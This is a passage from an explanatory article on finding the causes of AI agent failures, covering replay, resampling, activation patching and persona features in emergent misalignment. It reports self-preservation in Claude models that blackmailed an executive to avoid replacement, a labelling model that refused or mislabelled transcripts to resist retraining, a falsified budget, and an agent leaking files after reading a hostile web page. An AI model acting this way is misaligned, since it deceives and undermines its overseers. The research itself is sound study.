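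Bonagiri and colleagues report that CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. They confirmed 201 of these repairs, all on the programming benchmark, by running the corrected code. The other 354 are based on predicted outcomes. A rival method, which had the model revise its own answer, repaired 80.3% of failures on the programming benchmark, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, but it made larger changes.

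A successful replacement shows that the run could still be saved at that step, but the step itself may not have been at fault. Suppose a coding agent misreads an error message at step 4 and works on the wrong file until step 30. Replacing step 30 with an action that opens the right file might rescue the run, although step 30 was reasonable given the earlier misreading. In a maths problem, replacing the last step with the correct answer always corrects the result, even if the mistake came earlier.

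Looking for the earliest successful replacement does not fully solve this problem. A replacement at step 1 could include a warning about the error message, which would prevent the misreading at step 4. If the hint is good enough, the earliest replacement that rescues the run is nearly always at step 1. The definition of the decisive step makes sense only if the replacement corrects an error in that step and adds no other help.

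Canale and Soulis limit how much a replacement action can help the agent. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The model diagnosing a failed run may replace one action. The benchmark removes explanatory text from the replacement so that the model can't use it to advise the agent, which then continues alone.

Canale and Soulis also control for luck. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering from a given point whichever action replaces the original, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. They therefore replay the original action five times from the same point and subtract its success rate from that of the replacement. They call the difference causal repair. The best of 13 models achieved 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures, and all 13 failed to repair the same five.

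They acknowledge that an intervention can work without targeting the earliest cause. That may not matter to someone who wants to save a run in progress, but a model that was good at explaining failures was not necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs, but it did worst of the five models that had to watch runs as they happened and decide whether to replace an action.

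A failed replacement doesn't rule out a step as a cause either. All three replacements CausalFlow proposes may be bad. The failure may also have been overdetermined or preempted, in which case the run still fails after one error is corrected.

### What a sampled model would have done

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities. When an analyst changes an instruction to find out what the agent would have done on that occasion, it is not obvious whether the sampler should reuse the random draws from the original run or make new ones.

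Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for fresh draws. If the prompt was x and the output was y, the probability that a different prompt x* would have produced y* is simply

P(y* | x*)

This formula does not include the original output, y, so anyone who can run the model can estimate the answer by running it on x* several times, without access to its code. For an agent, Beckers's general account implies keeping the steps before a change as they were and sampling the later ones again, which is how most replay methods work.

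In 2025, Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. separately proposed a rival account that reuses the original random draws. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, in which the sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find out what would have happened under a different prompt, the analyst changes the prompt and repeats the calculation with the same random numbers. The choice then switches from one token to another only if the new prompt multiplied the second token's probability by a larger factor than the first's.

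The two accounts can give different answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent makes a single random choice about whether to leak a file, and that it leaks in 60% of runs with an ambiguous instruction and 20% of runs with a clear one. In one run, the instruction was ambiguous and the agent leaked the file. With fresh draws, it would have had a 20% chance of leaking under a clear instruction, so the probability of necessity is 80%. If the sampler reuses the draws, every draw that leads to a leak under the clear instruction also leads to one under the ambiguous instruction. A third of the leaks under the ambiguous instruction would therefore still have happened under the clear one, so the probability of necessity is 67%.

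Both answers fit the failure rates, which only show that the probability is between 67% and 100%. Beckers points out that samplers can behave identically in every test and still differ in what would have happened with the same random draws. He also objects that, if the sampler takes its starting point from the clock, the answer could depend on the day of the run. The Gumbel method avoids this by using its own sampler, but its answer then depends partly on the analyst's choice of sampler.

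Reusing random draws removes some of the random variation between two runs, so researchers can compare models with fewer samples. But it also favours outcomes close to the original, which Beckers considers a drawback when the aim is to find a change that would have made a difference. Fresh draws seem better for preventing failures, because an agent's future runs will not repeat the failed run's random numbers.

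### Checking that the replay is faithful

Under either account, the analyst has to restore the agent's original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run the counterfactual, or use an estimator that such runs have validated. In the counterfactual run, the same agent continues from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the feature blamed for the failure. They also want researchers to measure how often a restored run matches the original, and found no existing method for which this rate had been reported.

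Their own experiment shows why it matters. They saved snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random. Fixed rules chose the actions, so a language model could not have caused any differences. The restored data was identical to the saved data, but continuing from the restored snapshots gave a different result from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

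The snapshot did not record the live run's position in the stream of random numbers that produced the tool failures. When the researchers saved that position and restored it before continuing, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

Comparing restored copies with one another, a common check, would have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because they all started at the same wrong place in the stream. Comparing them with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, revealed the error. Comparing only successes and failures would also have missed it, because the final outcome never differed. The experiment therefore does not show that such errors change the conclusions of studies with real agents.

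A restored run has to match the original step by step if the aim is to find out what would have happened with the same random draws, but with fresh draws it only has to produce the same distribution of outcomes. Shen and colleagues accepted a rebuilt run only if every observation matched the recording, apart from details such as times and temporary file names. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs, so their results leave out tasks whose environments behave unpredictably.

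Restoring a saved state and then editing only the agent's history does not undo the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake at step 8. Removing that step from its history does not bring back the file, so the agent continues with a record that does not match its surroundings. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the analyst has to restore the state from before step 8. Editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent remembers, which can also be large. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models read the same false claim either as their own thought or as coming from another source, such as a user or a tool. Changing the apparent source raised the rate at which they corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

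### Sentences of reasoning as steps

An analyst can also treat each sentence of a model's chain of thought as a step. To rerun the model from a step, the analyst has to restore only the text up to that point, since there are no files or tools. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with models solving maths problems. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence, had the model continue many times, and compared the final answers with those it reached when the sentence stayed in place.

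A resampled sentence often means the same as the original, which would make an important sentence seem to have no effect. The researchers therefore counted only replacements that differed in meaning. Most of the sentences with the largest effects set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less, though they made up much of the text.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the blackmail scenario described in the previous section. Resampling the model's sentences about avoiding replacement had little effect on whether it went on to blackmail the executive, even though such sentences often came before the blackmail and made self-preservation look like the motive.

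Removing a sentence may not remove the idea it expressed. If an analyst removes "I need to stop them from replacing me", the model may write something similar two sentences later and still choose blackmail. The removed sentence then looks unimportant, although the idea may have been necessary. This resembles preemption, with the later sentence as the backup cause.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling again whenever a sentence with a similar meaning reappeared, until the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning. The number of attempts this takes measures the idea's resilience, meaning how strongly the model tends to return to it. They then measured the effect on the outcome using only reasoning from which the idea had disappeared. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. Self-preservation statements were easier to remove,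 and the outcome changed little without them.

The repeated resampling also has an advantage over writing a replacement by hand, because the new text is always text the model could have produced. In the researchers' comparisons, handwritten edits had smaller and less stable effects. But resampling until an idea disappears may select unusual lines of reasoning, which could differ from the original in ways besides the missing idea.

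Despite this result, the threat of replacement may still have mattered, since Anthropic found that it led some models to blackmail even without a goal conflict. Removing a sentence about self-preservation from the model's reasoning leaves the threat in the prompt, where the model can still act on it. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern with hints that influenced a model's answer without being mentioned. The hints shifted the reasoning slightly at many points rather than through any single sentence. To test a reason that the model never writes down, an analyst has to change the prompt or the network itself.

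## Testing necessity and sufficiency inside the network

An analyst changes the network itself by changing its activations, the numbers its parts produce as it processes an input. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads move information between tokens, and an MLP block, whose neurons transform the information at each token. Both blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

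Heads, neurons, blocks and layers are components. A concept may also correspond to a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers in the residual stream. Steering strengthens the concept by adding a multiple of that direction to the residual stream, or weakens it by subtracting one.

An analyst who has the model's weights can treat the network as a structural causal model. The input supplies the external conditions, and a known equation determines each activation from earlier ones (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023, *The Hydra Effect*). The analyst can therefore set any activation to a chosen value and compute exactly what follows. But there are far too many equations to work out which components a failure depends on just by reading them, so the analyst still has to experiment.

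### Removing and inserting activations

The experiments usually start with two similar prompts. The model misbehaves on one (the failing run) but not on the other (the normal run). The analyst records the activations in both and then runs two tests:

- Necessity: repeat the failing run, but replace a component's activation with its value from the normal run. If the misbehaviour stops, it depended on that activation.
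- Sufficiency: repeat the normal run, but insert the component's activation from the failing run. If the misbehaviour appears, that activation was enough to produce it in an otherwise normal run.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Ablation is any removal of an activation, whatever value the analyst puts in its place. The necessity test applies the but-for test to a component. The sufficiency test shows what the component can do when the other candidate causes are absent, like placing one obstacle on an empty track in the simulated car crashes.

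### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose two attention heads are active in the failing run and inactive in the normal run. The failure may need both heads (an AND gate), or either head may be enough (an OR gate).

| Gate | Remove one head from the failing run | Insert one head into the normal run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Failure stops, so the test finds each head | No failure, so the test misses each head |
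| OR | Failure continues, so the test misses each head | Failure appears, so the test finds each head |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this pattern in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and add a third gate, the ADDER, whose components each contribute a separate amount. Both tests find its members. Most methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, rely on removing components, so they tend to miss members of OR gates.

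Running both tests on every component still isn't enough when gates are nested. Suppose three components combine in the same way as the factors in the leaked file:

F = m and (a or w)

Removing one component at a time identifies only m. Inserting one at a time identifies none, because no component is enough on its own to cause the failure. Both tests miss a and w, although the failure needs at least one of them. Chen and colleagues avoid this case in their proof by assuming that each gate feeds directly into the output.

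A search that keeps its earlier changes in place can find more. The earlier method for finding a necessary set, which puts factors back one at a time, also works here if the analyst starts from the normal run. To find a sufficient set, the analyst starts from the failing run, removes one component at a time, and restores it if the failure stops. The remaining components are either {m, a} or {m, w}, depending on the order of removal.

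Researchers call a circuit faithful if it can do the task alone, and complete if removing it ruins the task. For an AND gate, the smallest faithful circuit has both heads, and the smallest complete circuit has just one, which can be either. For an OR gate, the smallest faithful circuit has one head and the smallest complete circuit has both. Faithful circuits thus correspond to sufficient sets and complete circuits to necessary sets, which the earlier section linked through hitting sets.

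### Backups and corrections

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warned that interpretability researchers had adopted the counterfactual theory of causation without dealing with its known problems. One is overdetermination. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation, removing either one barely lowers that activation, and an analyst may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expected this to be common because developers can prune networks heavily without losing much performance. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components usually add together, so each has some measurable effect alone.

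Preemption is better documented. When an analyst removes one component, another may take over its function, which makes the first look less important than it was. The analyst won't find this backup without first removing the component it replaces.

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways: how much its output directly raised the score of the model's answer, and how much that score fell when they replaced the output. For most layers and prompts, replacement had the smaller effect, although they had expected its effect to be at least as large because it could also disrupt later layers. If a layer's output directly adds 5 points to the answer's score and replacing it lowers the score by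 only 2, the rest of the network has made up the other 3.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The compensation was usually only partial. The developers had not trained the model with dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout did not cause the effect. Some of the compensation came from late MLP blocks rather than a backup. These blocks normally lowered the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone.

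Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar correction in undamaged networks. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. The correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the correction that would have followed, which makes the layer's effect look smaller. Correction cannot explain all compensation, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern even though earlier work had found backup heads in it.

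Mueller's other concern was that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third, as with the boulder that made the hiker duck. Analysts often keep only components that affect the final output, so they can miss where an important component gets its information. In a small model that continued numbered lists, earlier researchers had found a feature for "the next item" with no apparent source. Mueller looked for the causes of that feature rather than of the output, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences to detectors of increasing sequences.

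### Testing components together

Mueller recommended using both removal and insertion, and testing combinations of components where possible. Chen and colleagues combined removal and insertion in three existing methods for finding circuits. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only removal found it, an OR gate if only insertion did, and an ADDER gate if both did.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small with three language tasks, such as working out who received a drink in a sentence about two people. Removing one connection from a supposed OR gate had little effect, as expected, while removing one from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. The OR gates mostly joined components that did the same job, as backups would. When the researchers removed whole circuits of equal size, those found with both tests did more damage than those found by removal alone,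 so using both tests had missed fewer backups. The gate labels are less certain, because a connection can be misclassified if one test returns many more connections than the other.

When a group of neurons is small, researchers can test every combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that help a model put "an" before a vowel, testing all 64 combinations with most other neurons in the same layers switched off. Removing any single neuron hardly changed the model's predictions, but removing several together could change them substantially. In another group, which copied text from the prompt, removing one neuron raised the average disturbance from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy therefore has to be measured separately for each group.

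How much a behaviour depends on a single attention head varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, when the image conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one head alone would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

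The heads in Qwen-VL 7B work more like the voters in the 17–2 election described earlier, where no single vote decides the result, than like an OR gate. Removing one head still narrowed the lead of the answer that the heads supported. Measuring that lead can therefore reveal contributions that a plain but-for test would miss, because that test checks only whether the answer changes.

### What replaces a removed activation

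The but-for test needs a definite alternative, and for an activation there are several common choices:

- Zero ablation sets it to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts.
- Resampling uses its value from an unrelated prompt.
- Patching uses its value from a closely matched prompt.

Whether a component counts as necessary can depend on the value used to replace its output. Suppose a failure needs a component's output to be above 2, along with other conditions. The output is 6 in the failing run, 5 in the matched normal run and 3 on average. Replacing 6 with 5 or 3 leaves the failure in place, but replacing it with 0 stops it, so the component counts as necessary only under zero ablation.

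Both answers are valid. A matched prompt tests what differs between two runs and holds their shared background fixed, much like the causal field in Mackie's account. It suits an investigator who wants to know why the model misbehaved on one prompt but not the other. Zero ablation can reveal a condition that both runs share, but it can also stop a failure merely by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled, except for units that are normally at zero.

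An average can be just as unnatural. If two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which no run would produce. Resampling gives realistic values, but each one also carries features specific to another prompt. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts and found that single replacements varied widely, although their average removed the layer's direct contribution almost completely.

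Patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same part of a network, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows with networks trained on a synthetic task. Removing a component after training also doesn't show how the network would have behaved if trained without it, since it might have learned another way to do the component's job. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes this point about compressing models.

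### Patching harmful requests

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used patching to look for the source of harmful answers in six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset with harmless versions that differed by a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a book.

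For each component, they ran the harmful prompt with activations from the harmless run and calculated an indirect effect:

IE = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the prediction towards the harmless run.

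Most middle layers had almost no effect, while late layers had positive effects and the final layer had a negative one. The positive effects came mainly from MLP blocks and reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only about 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful content arises in the late MLP blocks, which send a signal to a small set of neurons in the final layer that act as a gate.

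The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It tested only removal, so it did not show that activations from a harmful run would make a model answer a harmless prompt harmfully. It also measured the next token, not whether an answer was harmful. The model's predictions for a bomb and a book differ partly because the topics differ and, if it refuses to discuss the bomb, partly because it refuses. A patch that turned a refusal into the start of a tutorial would also have a positive effect.

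On the bomb and book prompts, patching layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an effect of 0.26, and the most likely next token changed from "calor" to "shelter". Neither token looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

The layer results are also hard to interpret. Ganguli and Moraffah describe replacing all of a layer's hidden states. If the patch replaced everything the layer passes on, later layers would compute exactly what they did in the harmless run, and every layer would have the largest possible effect. The near-zero and negative results suggest that the patch replaced less. The MLP results avoid this ambiguity because those patches replaced only what each block added to the residual stream.

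The evidence for a few gating neurons is also weak. The researchers patched tiny blocks of neighbouring neurons and found effects of around 0.0001, which were not significant. They inferred that few neurons were responsible, but patching a few decisive neurons should have had a large effect. The result fits better with many neurons each contributing a little, or with backup neurons compensating for the patched ones. Patching larger groups together could help distinguish these explanations.

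In every model, patching the final layer pushed predictions further from the harmless run, which the researchers describe as a collapse of the distribution. Their most direct test of behaviour was a defence that steered three late layers towards "harmless". It improved the model's resistance to harmful prompts by about 4%, according to a language-model judge, and they report that the model could still handle harmless ones. This shows that steering these layers can help a little, but not that they were necessary for the harmful answers.

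### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same failure with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

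The researchers looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, on GPT-4o's middle layer. It had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.
2. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
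3. They added each feature's direction to the original model to see which ones made it misbehave.
4. They subtracted the strongest ones from the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour decreased.

This left ten features, several of them related to sarcasm. The strongest, which the researchers called the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on instructions to play a character without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned models. Adding it also made the original model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data, which suggests why training would strengthen the feature, and with it the persona's other habits.

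Wang and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting features on the same 44 prompts, but steering is less precise than removing or inserting an actual activation. For each feature, they used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Adding a feature at that strength shows that it can cause misbehaviour, but not that it was enough at the strength it had after the bad training. Similarly, subtraction can push a feature below its normal level, which might stop misbehaviour that never depended on the feature.

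They also picked the features by their effect on the same prompts used to measure it, so some of the effects may be inflated. A later replication addressed this concern with random features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced emergent misalignment in four open models, using subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They then steered the original models with about 30 features each, chosen for their meaning. The test had eight open-ended questions with 30 answers to each, and the table shows the highest rates of misaligned answers:

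| Model | Steering with the best feature | Bad training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Like Wang and colleagues, they allowed up to 10% of the answers to be incoherent. Only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, but random features almost never did. In the three models where they compared the two, the highest misalignment rate averaged at most 0.2% for random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The effect was therefore not just caused by disturbing the network.

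Subtracting one feature from the misaligned Gemma 2 models cut misalignment to around 1%, but the features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across all three kinds of advice. This result would fit an OR gate, in which a feature is enough to cause the failure but not needed for it. Adding features that the bad training had weakened also reduced misalignment. Strengthening one linked to the assistant's role cut it from 22.9% to 1.7% in the medical Llama model. Neither subtracting nor adding features made the misaligned models more coherent.

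In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested removal more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any bad training, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, described once as coming from a reckless speaker and once as coming from a cautious one. The differences in its activations between the two readings gave a small set of directions, called a subspace. Setting the activations along those directions to zero removes their contribution without pushing the model the opposite way.

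| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training only | 27.7% | |
| Remove the subspace throughout bad training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove it only after training, when the model answers | 36% fewer than without removal | 2% more |
| Add it to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% | No misalignment |

In this one model, the subspace was necessary for the misalignment to form and sufficient to produce it. Once the misalignment had formed, removing the subspace reduced it by only about a third. The rest may have reached the output by other routes, or this kind of removal may have been too weak. An edit to the trained weights also failed. The same dose of the subspace still brought the behaviour back, and 97% of the subspace had re-formed in the space the edit had cleared.

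Prevention had a serious drawback, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this score partly overlaps with the measure of misalignment, so the fall is not independent evidence of damage. Still, the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character rather than a specific route from narrow to broad misbehaviour. The random control also does not show how specific the effect was, because the random directions may have accounted for much less of the model's activity.

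Nadaf cites another experiment that shows why removal and subtraction need separate tests. When researchers subtracted a persona direction throughout the bad training of a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attributed the increase to the training compensating for the subtraction, but they ran each condition only once.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation of the failure, that bad training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart instead of just strengthening a bad one. It proposes adding a second training goal that preserves how the model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still became harmful, the shift towards a bad character could happen without that damage. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the added goal might have blocked the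 shift as well as the damage.

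## Choosing where to intervene

Experiments on prompts, agent runs and activations often reveal several factors, any one of which could have been changed to prevent a failure. Gemini 3 Pro's falsified budget, for example, had at least four. Any of them could be the intervention point, the factor that someone changes to prevent the failure from recurring. Passing the but-for test isn't enough to make a factor the root cause, because the data centre's electricity supply passes it for every failure.

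### Why one factor gets called the cause

When people name the cause of a problem, they tend to pick whatever departed from normal. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an experiment about a university department where assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Readers of the story mostly said that the professor caused the problem, although the two had done the same thing. Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by saying that people think first of alternatives in which events go more normally. They consider this habit useful because it points to things worth changing. By "normal" they mean what usually happens, what the rules require, or how something is supposed to work.

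Halpern and Hitchcock built this idea into the formal definition of a cause by ranking altered scenarios by how normal they are. One version of their definition accepts a factor only if the altered scenario is at least as normal as what really happened, and the more normal that scenario is, the higher the factor ranks as a cause. A data centre without power is less normal than one with power, so this version excludes electricity. If company policy requires approval for outgoing mail, restoring the approval step makes the scenario more normal, so the unapproved mail tool M becomes a strong candidate.

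The drawback is that a dangerous condition can become normal. If every company lets its agents send mail without approval, M no longer stands out and the hostile web page looks like the cause, even though an approval step would still have stopped the leak. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a similar process at NASA, where engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals before the Challenger disaster.

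The choice also depends on what each party can control. The user can write a clearer instruction and the administrator can require approval, but neither can rewrite a stranger's web page. The company can only filter what the agent reads. Each could name a different cause of the leak and be right that changing it would help.

### How people divide causation between humans and AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these intuitions on people in the UK and the US. In their story, an AI system hacks bank accounts after an exchange with a user. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. The ratings depended on who had made the decisions:

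| Version of the story | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal and the hacking, and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

In the first version, participants thought the losses were about as likely to have happened without the user as without the AI. They still rated the user as much more of a cause, so they were not just applying the but-for test.

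Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human did it, the human scored 84 and the AI 56. A human following full instructions scored 22 points higher than an AI doing the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse.

Another study added the AI's developer, a company that had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI when the AI had chosen to hack. The user's rating fell, while the AI's hardly changed.

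The last study changed only how the story described the AI, splitting it into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. In the version where the user merely asks for money, this cut the user's rating from 51 to 25. The user made the same request under both descriptions, so stopping it would have been equally effective in both.

All five studies used variants of one fictional crime, and participants gave ratings instead of making real decisions. The results may still matter for liability, because courts often rely on common sense about causation. For prevention, they are more of a warning. An investigating team may share the participants' intuitions, so drawing the AI as two boxes instead of one could shift the team's attention away from the user.

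### Finding the cheapest necessary set

A company that wants to prevent another leak can set aside the question of which factor deserves the name and compare costs instead. Suppose it would cost 5 units to require approval for mail (removing M), 1 to make the instruction clear (removing A) and 3 to filter web pages (removing W). The task is to choose a group of factors R that minimises

total cost = sum of the costs of the factors in R

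on condition that removing R prevents the failure. For a monotone failure, this means that R must contain a member of every sufficient set. The leak's sufficient sets are {M, A} and {M, W}:

| Factors removed | Cost | Prevents the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No |
| W | 3 | No |
| A and W | 4 | Yes |
| M | 5 | Yes |
| M and A | 6 | Yes, but A is unnecessary |

The cheapest fix is to remove A and W, even though M is the only necessary factor and has the highest degree of responsibility. If every removal costs money, the cheapest fix is a necessary set, because dropping an unneeded member would save money.

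The margin is small, since removing M would be cheaper if the filter cost 5 instead of 3. Such costs are usually rough guesses, so it helps to report how far off they would have to be to change the answer.

The calculation also changes if the company has had other incidents. Suppose the agent once mailed a customer an outdated price list. That incident required both the mail tool and a stale database, and fixing the database would cost 2. Requiring approval for mail would have prevented both incidents at a cost of 5. Without that requirement, the company would have to fix the instruction, the web pages and the database, at a total cost of 6.

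### Side effects, imperfect fixes and new routes

These costs exclude a fix's effect on the agent's ordinary work. Suppose the filter also deletes useful text, at a cost of 4, and approval delays urgent mail, at a cost of 2. Removing A and W now costs 8 and removing M costs 7, so removing M becomes the better choice.

Lynch and colleagues found that a prompt change that reduced labelling errors could have a large side effect. They had Claude models label transcripts in which another model refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would help train such behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls, compared with 27.8% without that sentence. Keeping the sentence but defining compliance more strictly cut wrong labels to 6.7%. But the model then gave no usable label in 75.6%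 of calls, mostly because it refused to choose, so only about 18% of calls produced the right label. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right label in 92.2% of calls.

One way to handle side effects is to rule out any fix with serious ones. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude searched for training methods that would correct failures in other models. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect safety score that the method closed, and excluded methods that damaged the models' general capabilities.

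Fixes also fail some of the time. Suppose a tired employee approves a bad message 2% of the time, the instruction is still unclear 5% of the time, and the filter misses 10% of hostile pages. If these errors are independent, at least one prompt gets through with probability

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

The total for each fix is then its cost plus the expected damage if the same circumstances arise once more. Using the original costs, without side effects:

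| Factors removed | Cost | Chance of a leak | Total if a leak costs 20 | Total if a leak costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and W | 4 | 14.5% | 6.9 | 149 |
| M | 5 | 2% | 5.4 | 25 |
| M, A and W | 9 | 0.29% | 9.1 | 11.9 |

Removing A and W is now worse than removing M because both removals have to work. For a very damaging leak, removing all three is worthwhile, even though removing M alone would be enough if approval never failed. This is the usual argument for several layers of defence. It is weaker if the layers fail together. For example, a page written cleverly enough to pass the filter might also lead the agent to write a message that looks harmless to the employee.

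A fix can also open a new route to the failure. If staff find approval slow and give the agent the unapproved upload tool from the earlier example, removing M no longer prevents the leak, but removing A and W still does. If the agent instead starts reading calendar invitations, which can also contain hostile text, removing A and W is no longer enough, but requiring approval for mail still prevents the leak. The better choice depends partly on whether the agent is more likely to gain new ways of sending files or new sources of text. New sources of text seem the greater worry for an agent that reads whatever strangers send it.

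### Where Claude's blackmail came from

The most detailed public account of a developer going from a failure to a fix concerns the blackmail experiments described earlier. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail:

1. Anthropic's training for good behaviour accidentally rewarded it.
2. The model picked it up from other training, such as training to improve its capabilities.
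3. The safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on habits from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text.

They concluded that the third possible cause was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, while the blackmail test put the model in charge of an email account.

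Several results support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had mainly affected its behaviour as Claude. In another experiment, a model misbehaved less after researchers trained it on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before its chat training, although the stories were not about blackmail and the chat training was unchanged. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Even a model without the special training improved during reinforcement learning.

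That last result counts against the first explanation, because faulty rewards for good behaviour should have made the model worse. It is much weaker evidence about the second, because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless and so could not show whether training for capabilities had encouraged blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of the later training, run on a smaller model, reduced misconduct only slightly before levelling off. This is consistent with a gap in the safety training, but that run also concentrated on alignment data.

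The researchers then compared ways to close the gap. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, which are tests that offer a model a tempting but wrong action. These covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
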